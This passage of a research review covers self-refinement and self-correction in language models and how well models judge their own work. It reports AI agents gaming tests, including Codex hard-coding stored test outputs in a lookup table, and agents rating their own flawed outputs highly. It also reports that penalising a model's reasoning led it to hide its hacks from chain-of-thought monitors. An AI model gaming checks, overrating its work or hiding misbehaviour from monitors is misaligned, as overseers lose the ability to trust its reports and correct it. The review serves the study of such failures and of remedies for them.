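| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

None of the translations had measurably improved. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but only because it was already near its maximum. A model can't score itself above 0, so a bias of 21.9 means that the average human score was −21.9 or lower, close to the worst possible.

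In one example, the original sentence says that a group of four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored this at −11. In the next two drafts, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but left the mistranslation in place. The human marker still gave the last draft −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0.

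Refinement made outputs more fluent, though the prompt asked for a different kind of improvement. On the concept sentences, the rate at which GPT-3.5 covered every concept rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round and then levelled off, while its own estimate of its coverage rose much faster.

These results seem to conflict with the essay experiment, where the scores from a judge with no history stayed close to the human graders' scores. Xu and colleagues' models also saw only the latest draft and feedback, yet their bias grew. The most likely reason is that the scores were used differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft, so the model's scores for its accepted drafts could never fall, even if the translation got worse. In the essay experiment, the scores from the judge without history didn't affect which essays were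 kept. The languages may also have played a part, since a model that misreads Yoruba when translating will probably misread it when checking.

Larger models and models that received accurate outside feedback showed less self-bias, and the feedback also led to real improvement in the outputs.

### Choosing among its own answers

Refinement assumes that a model is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They sampled several answers to each question from a model and scored one at random. Then they asked the model to pick the best of its answers and scored its choice. If models can judge their own work, the chosen answer should score higher than the random one.

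In 54 of 56 comparisons, covering maths, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B went from 77.7% to 78.8%, while the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. The clearest improvement was on trivia questions, where Llama 2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4%. That gain is small, but it was measured on nearly 18,000 questions, so it is real.

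Llama 2 7B did worse than chance on the same trivia questions, scoring 20.2% with its own choices and 37.1% with random picks. It may have preferred its worse answers or often replied in the wrong format, which counted as choosing the worst answer available.

A lack of significant gains doesn't prove that models have no ability to choose between answers. Choosing can only help when some of the answers are right and others wrong, so it does little for a model that samples similar answers. The more recent agents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran on Terminal-Bench did gain a little from choosing among their own attempts, though far less than when the choice was based on tests.

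The newest models still overrate their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), describing an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give graphic design and planning research projects as example tasks and explain that graders hold the models to the standard they expect of people. None of the six models in Hong's test met that standard on any task. They preferred their own output to better human work, and on research tasks they tended to settle for their first attempt. A refinement loop would make them keep revising, but they would still compare drafts with the same bias toward their own work.

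### When the judge is a test suite

Coding loops that rely on tests avoid self-bias because a program's style doesn't affect whether it passes, at least if someone other than the model wrote the tests. A model's own tests can pass its wrong code. But even with independent tests, passing is only a proxy for working software, and a loop can optimise for it just as it can for a judge's score.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 large programming jobs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each job, the agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test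 did both in a single query. If the shares of tests that a program passes are $s_{\text{val}}$ for the visible set and $s_{\text{test}}$ for the hidden one, the reward hacking gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, for example, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The 90th percentile of this gap (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though, so a short program can still have a large gap.

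The most blatant case involved a C compiler. The agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software selected programs by their visible test scores, so it discarded the genuine compiler in favor of the lookup table.

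Deliberate tricks like that were rare. Far more often, the agent built each feature separately and the pieces didn't fit together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Calling that reward hacking stretches the term, since an honest programmer who lacked the skill would leave the same gap, though the distinction makes little difference to someone relying on the test report.

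*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of this work, studied loops in which an agent tries to make code faster or better over 100 steps. On Kernel-Bench, the agent optimised small routines that run on graphics chips. The public score measured the speed of the routine, and the real score measured the speed of training a whole AI model. On ALE-Bench, the agent optimised solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing, with a public score from a few cases and a real score from the full private set. The public score improved but the real one did not in 73.8% of Kernel-Bench results and 46.8% of ALE-Bench results. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between the share of tasks with public gains and the share with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

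The Kernel-Bench figure probably includes some real speedups. If a routine takes up 2% of training time and the agent doubles its speed, the whole job runs only 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 times as fast. A little timing noise could hide that gain, and the result would count as a hack.

Optimising for a grade need not make hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and kept the versions with better grades. On 38 held-out tests with GPU routines, the later versions hacked less often than the earlier ones, although nobody had selected for that. The experiment can't identify which rewrites were responsible.

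### Which remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to have the judge read each draft in a new conversation, without the history. In the essay experiment, this kept GPT-3.5's scores close to those of the human graders. It would probably work less well if the new scores guided the revisions, because the loop could then start to exploit that judge's errors too.

Using a different model as judge should help with errors that only the writer makes. Pan and colleagues never had one model judge another's writing, so their experiment doesn't show how much it helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that adding three judges trained on similar data may do little about a flaw that all three reward. Separate judges have a better record at catching cheating than at grading quality. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming tasks in which agents could easily hard-code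 the expected answers or edit the test files, and a model judge was very good at spotting the clear cases. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, were hacks that the correctness tests had missed. The benchmark's developers added a model judge with a written rubric to find them.

Hidden tests added very little to the judge in the EvilGenie experiments, but they revealed most of what was wrong on SpecBench. This is probably because the hidden SpecBench tests checked whether the features worked together, which the visible ones did not. A hidden test can still only catch what its author thought of. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed a well-known suite of over 900 valid programs, but it also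 accepted invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice, because nothing in that suite checked for them.

Moving the harder tests into the visible set doesn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. It cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. A hidden test is useful only as long as it plays no part in choosing between drafts, because using its score to choose them optimises for that score.

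Human spot checks avoid that problem, and they can be small. Fifty translations and one marker were enough to expose a bias of 8 points or more on a 25-point scale. Ten random checks have a 97% chance of finding a problem that affects 30% of outputs, but only an 18% chance of finding one that affects 2%. A good way to run the checks, following the essay experiment, is to mix drafts from different rounds, hide which round each came from, and see whether the human and model scores diverge.

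Capping the number of rounds limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause. Most of the improvement people saw in GPT-3.5's essays came in the first rewrite, so stopping there would have lost little. But GPT-4 overrated its Yoruba translations by 8 points before any refinement, and the difference on Kernel-Bench was already 26 points at step 10. A cap can also cut off real gains, as it might have with GPT-4's essays. A spot check at each round is a better guide to when to stop than a fixed number of rounds.

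Asking the model to monitor itself is the least dependable option. Zhao and colleagues had their agents pause at intervals to review their progress and look for signs that they were exploiting the benchmark. The table shows the share of results in which the public score rose but the real score didn't.

| When the agent reviewed itself | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
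| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each rise in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps worked, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This has no obvious explanation, so the 15% result may be luck. Reviewing every improvement helped most on Kernel-Bench and did the most harm on ALE-Bench.

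### Can overseers rely on written critiques?

The critiques, reflections and reasoning that a model writes in a refinement loop are not always a reliable record of what it did and why. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was nearly always that everything looked good, and in one of Reflexion's notes the agent attributed a failure to the order of its search when it had actually lost track of a lamp.

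Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini while o3-mini worked on code. This could catch far more reward hacking than watching o3-mini's actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

That evidence gets worse if training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of such training from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During that run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the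 reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

The effect on an overseer is easy to work out. Suppose that 20% of solutions are hacks and that honest solutions never mention hacking. If 11.2% of hacks are silent, a solution with clean reasoning has a chance of being a hack of

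$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.112}{0.2 \times 0.112 + 0.8} \approx 2.7\%.$$

If 36.4% are silent, the chance is 8.3%. An admission is strong evidence in both cases, but a clean record is no longer useful evidence.

Self-Refine and Reflexion don't retrain the model, so their critiques are not under this pressure while the loop runs. The model may have picked up the habit in training, however, and models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of that ability than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. An overseer reviewing a refinement loop should therefore compare the drafts themselves, read the software's logs, such as which tests ran and which files changed, and treat the critiques as leads to check.

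## Do models trained to check their work still need these loops?

Self-Refine and Reflexion work without retraining the model. Since 2022, developers have also tried to train models to correct their own work. This has made part of the prompting redundant, mainly instructions that only tell the model to check its answer again. Loops still help when they bring in new information or have a fresh model call read the draft, and mathematics systems in 2026 still use such loops.

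### Training on the revised answer

Three months before Self-Refine, Anthropic researchers were already using critique and revision, but to produce training data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a chatbot that gave less harmful answers without having people label the harmful ones. Their method has five steps:

1. A model that aims only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out something harmful.
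2. A prompt tells the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The list is the "constitution".
3. Another prompt tells it to rewrite the answer without the harm.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with a new principle each time, for four revisions in all.
5. A model that has not yet learned to act as a chatbot trains on the requests and the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.

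In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. The training data contains only the request and the revised answer, so the new model learns to give that answer straight away rather than to revise.

Bai and colleagues ran this on 182,831 requests, which produced about 730,000 revisions. People who compared the models in conversation found the new model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. It became the least harmful of the three after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model's judgements of harm replaced the human ones.

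The critique step mattered less than the revision. Small models did worse when they skipped the critique and rewrote their answers directly, but large models did about as well without it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Most of that improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harm. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

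### Why models learn not to change their answers

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a model to revise its own answers. They gave it two attempts at each problem, with a prompt in between saying that there might be an error, without revealing whether there was one. They used the answer key to set rewards during training but gave the model no feedback from it during testing, so the tests measured intrinsic self-correction, which prompting alone had rarely produced.

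Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition maths problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples:

- When the examples showed only successful corrections, the model's score fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. It had never seen a right answer left alone, and it spoiled 19.6% of all its answers.
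- When the examples paired a wrong answer with a right one, the score rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.
- When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, the score was 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The examples also went out of date. They contained the original model's mistakes, but the model began to make different mistakes as it trained. It got better at correcting the stored answers and worse at correcting its own.

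Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because the model practises on its latest mistakes. But simply rewarding correct answers taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems by learning to solve each one at the first attempt and then repeating that answer, so it never needs to learn to correct itself. It then repeats its answers on new problems too, where the first answer may be wrong.

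Kumar and colleagues called their remedy SCoRe, and it has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and *D* measures the drift, this stage maximises the average of

$$r_2 - \beta D,$$

where *β* sets the size of the penalty. The first attempts stay as flawed as before, so the model can earn more only by improving on them.

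The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress, for a total of

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha (r_2 - r_1).$$

The table shows what each outcome earns if *α* is 2.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

In theory, a model could now get the highest reward by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. That does not seem to have happened in maths, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%. In programming, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

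### What SCoRe gained

Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash for the maths and Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval. The last two columns show the share of all answers that revision corrected and the share that it changed from right to wrong.

| Test and method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
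| Maths, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Maths, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 to +4.4 points, a gain of 15.6. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. On HumanEval, most of the gain came from fixing more programs.

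A better baseline for the maths result is a model given the same kind of training for a single attempt. That model scored 61.8%, so SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, and required generating twice as many answers.

SCoRe did better when both methods used the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent ones raised accuracy by 7.4%. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5%. Few experiments show unaided revision beating fresh attempts, and this one needed a model trained to revise. *S2R*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, applied a similar idea to weaker models, first fine-tuning them on examples of self-checking and self-correction and then using reinforcement learning.

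### Correction inside a single answer

Reasoning models can check and revise their work within one response, often after a word such as "Wait". To measure how much this fixes, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to mark each point where a solution reached a possible final answer. They treated the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection, and checked whether the answer had changed.

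More than 90% of the reflections only confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

If a model notices a mistake partway through its working and fixes it before reaching an answer, these figures count that as a correct first try. The finding is therefore about revising a finished answer, which is also what Self-Refine prompts a model to do.

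Kang and colleagues then tested whether the reflections were useful as training data. They cut solutions off after each of the first six answers and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on solutions with six answers scored about four points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Almost all of the improvement (3.75 points) was in the first answer, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. As with Constitutional AI, training on text produced by revision mainly improved the first attempt.

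### Planting errors in a model's own reasoning

Self-correction is hard to study using a model's natural mistakes, because a model that fails to fix one may not know the right answer. Two studies from 2025 planted errors instead, and their main findings seem to disagree.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested recovery in the middle of a solution:

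1. A model writes the first 100 tokens of its solution to a maths problem.
2. Another model inserts an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division.
3. The first model continues from the altered text as if it had written all of it.
4. A grader with the correct solution marks the result.

In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered opening used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

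The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. In the last column, the altered opening came from a different model.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
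| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

R1 recovered almost completely, the large ordinary models recovered a little under half the time, and the small ones rarely did. QwQ did much worse with another model's opening, apparently because it started checking its work only when the text resembled its own style.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own reply, which the model can continue or end. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the model's accuracies in the two versions, Tsui defines the blind spot as

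$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28.4% of those in its own reply. In the simplest example, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrects this when it comes from the user, but when it is in the model's own reply, the model ends the reply there without correcting it.

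### Why the two results differ

The two studies disagree much less when similar models are compared. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97% on Tsui's version of GSM8K, and the small models Silver and colleagues tested also rarely recovered. Llama 3.3 70B was in the middle in both studies. Tsui found only a small blind spot in reasoning models, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies, which fits R1's near-complete recovery. The studies also differ in emphasis, with Tsui stressing how often ordinary models failed to recover and Silver and colleagues stressing that they could recover at all.

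The position of the error probably matters too. Silver and colleagues stopped the model partway through its solution, so it had to keep writing and could notice the conflict with the question as it went. A reply such as "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model is likely to stop there.

Only Tsui's design shows that a model could have fixed an error it left alone, because Silver and colleagues did not test a version with the error in the user's message. But moving the error there also means the model starts a new reply, and Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears.

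Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical fine-tuning example for ordinary models contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example contains 30 of them in one set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, even though most of the test questions were about maths and almost none of the training examples were.

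Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, R1. But every answer in this test was wrong, so prompting the model to doubt its answer could only help. Adding "Wait" after a right answer might lead the model to change it to a wrong one, as happened when prompts told GPT-3.5 to find problems.

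Planted errors also differ from a model's own. They often contradict the question, as the overtime rate did, so rereading the question is enough to expose them. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So the blind spot explains only a small part of why models leave their mistakes uncorrected.

### An instruction that changed nothing

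Many agents' prompts still include an instruction to reflect on their work. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this instruction helps in computer-aided engineering (CAE), where software simulates physical systems. Each of FoamBench's 110 tasks requires setting up a fluid-flow simulation, and a run succeeds only if its numbers are close to a reference solution.

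The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a general coding tool. It could run the simulator up to ten times per task and read the log after each run. It solved 106 tasks, and it again solved 106 after Shi and Zhang instructed the agent to reflect on the files and the script before running the simulator.

With only four failures left, the instruction could have added at most 3.6 points, so the test could not have detected much of a benefit. It also covered only a check before running, and not a note written after a failure, as in Reflexion. A test with less help for the agent would show more, since two other changes made a large difference:

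| Change | Tasks solved out of 110 |
|---|---|
| No more than two simulator commands | 79 |
| No more than three | 85 |
| No more than five | 99 |
| No more than ten | 106 |
| Ten commands, no access to tutorials | 89 |
| Ten commands, tutorials optional | 102 |
| Ten commands, tutorials compulsory | 106 |

Shi and Zhang attribute the rise from 79 to 106 to repair guided by the simulator's logs. This somewhat overstates the effect of repair, because some tasks need more than two commands even when nothing goes wrong. Still, the logs and tutorials gave the agent information it lacked, which the instruction to reflect did not.

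### Training agents to recover

Execution feedback helps only if the agent responds to it sensibly, and real tools often return errors unrelated to the agent's plan. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained agents to handle such errors. They recorded 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 were errors, and sorted the errors into eight families. They then built 557 simulated services with tools and databases, and made the tools return these kinds of errors at random.

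The training has three stages:

1. Nine models attempt the tasks. An analyser compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes rules for recovering from each kind of failure, 1,170 in total.
2. The agent learns from examples of recovery. In some, it continues from the first wrong step with the relevant rule in its prompt. In others, it restarts the task with the rule, or a simulated user corrects it. Only continuations that complete the task become training data.
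3. The agent practises by reinforcement learning, with errors in a fraction of its attempts. It also gets a signal for each action, based on how much more or less likely the action becomes when the rule is in the prompt.

The researchers remove the rule from the prompt before storing an example, so the agent has to learn to recover without it. Constitutional AI similarly drops the critique. But when an example continues from a failed attempt, it keeps the mistake, so the agent learns to repair its work as well as to do better on the first attempt.

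An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.6 across five tests of tool use and scored 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, a test with unreliable interactions. It beat the strongest rival methods on both. Other recent methods, including Agent-R, ReflectRL and LoongReflect, also learn from repaired attempts, but Dong and colleagues say those repairs never become general rules that the agent can reuse.

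### Proof systems that still use a loop

Mathematical proofs are a hard case for self-checking, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They rewarded the model for both tasks:

$$R = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{assessment score}.$$

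A flawed proof with a score of 0 earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

During training, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it had invented the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws existed, and the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

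Even after this training, the model did better with an outer loop. A single attempt is limited to 128,000 tokens, and on hard problems the model often detected that its proof was invalid but had too few tokens left to repair it. Passing the proof and its assessment to a new call provided more tokens for the repair, and average scores rose substantially over up to eight attempts.

For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, making 4,096 assessments before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts gave its answers to the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, 118 points out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

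Google DeepMind's Aletheia works on research mathematics with a similar loop. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe how it works:

1. A generator writes a candidate solution.
2. A verifier reads it and decides whether it is correct, needs minor fixes or has a critical flaw.
3. A correct solution becomes the final output.
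4. A solution with minor problems goes to a reviser and then back to the verifier.
5. A critically flawed solution is thrown away, and the generator starts again.

If the verifier has approved nothing when the attempts run out, Aletheia reports that it failed.

All three parts run on the same family of Gemini models, which already reason at length, so the verifier is not a stronger model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that a model notices more flaws when it sees the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make its own wrong conclusion look more plausible. The second explanation would fit Tsui's result, where a model also judges text better when it does not appear as its own unfinished work.

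Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores many ideas in parallel, using the same base model for both. On 30 olympiad problems, Aletheia scored 93% and Deep Think about 90% at its largest budget, a gap of roughly one problem. On PhD-level exercises, the gap was wider, about 46% to 38%. The researchers could not fix Aletheia's computing budget exactly, but it beat Deep Think at similar budgets and at larger ones.

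The loop also made the answers easier to trust. Aletheia offered solutions to fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. A mathematician may need hours to check one proof, so reporting that it found no solution is much more useful than offering a wrong one. In 2026 Aletheia produced the mathematics for a research paper on eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention, and it resolved four open questions from a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős.

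Later systems have kept the same design. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes mathematics agents as increasingly organised around repeated generation, critique and revision. In one of them, Danus, many workers share a record of facts that an independent model has approved, so one false approval could mislead all of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent points out possible errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real.

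A language model acting as verifier can still miss errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that agents working only in ordinary language are prone to subtle logical gaps, especially when they judge their own long proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) adds a stricter check. Its first agent, Rethlas, writes and revises a proof until a verification agent accepts it. A second agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean 4, a language in which software can check every step, and fills any gaps the translation exposes. Lean checks only the proof of the statement Archon wrote, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question.
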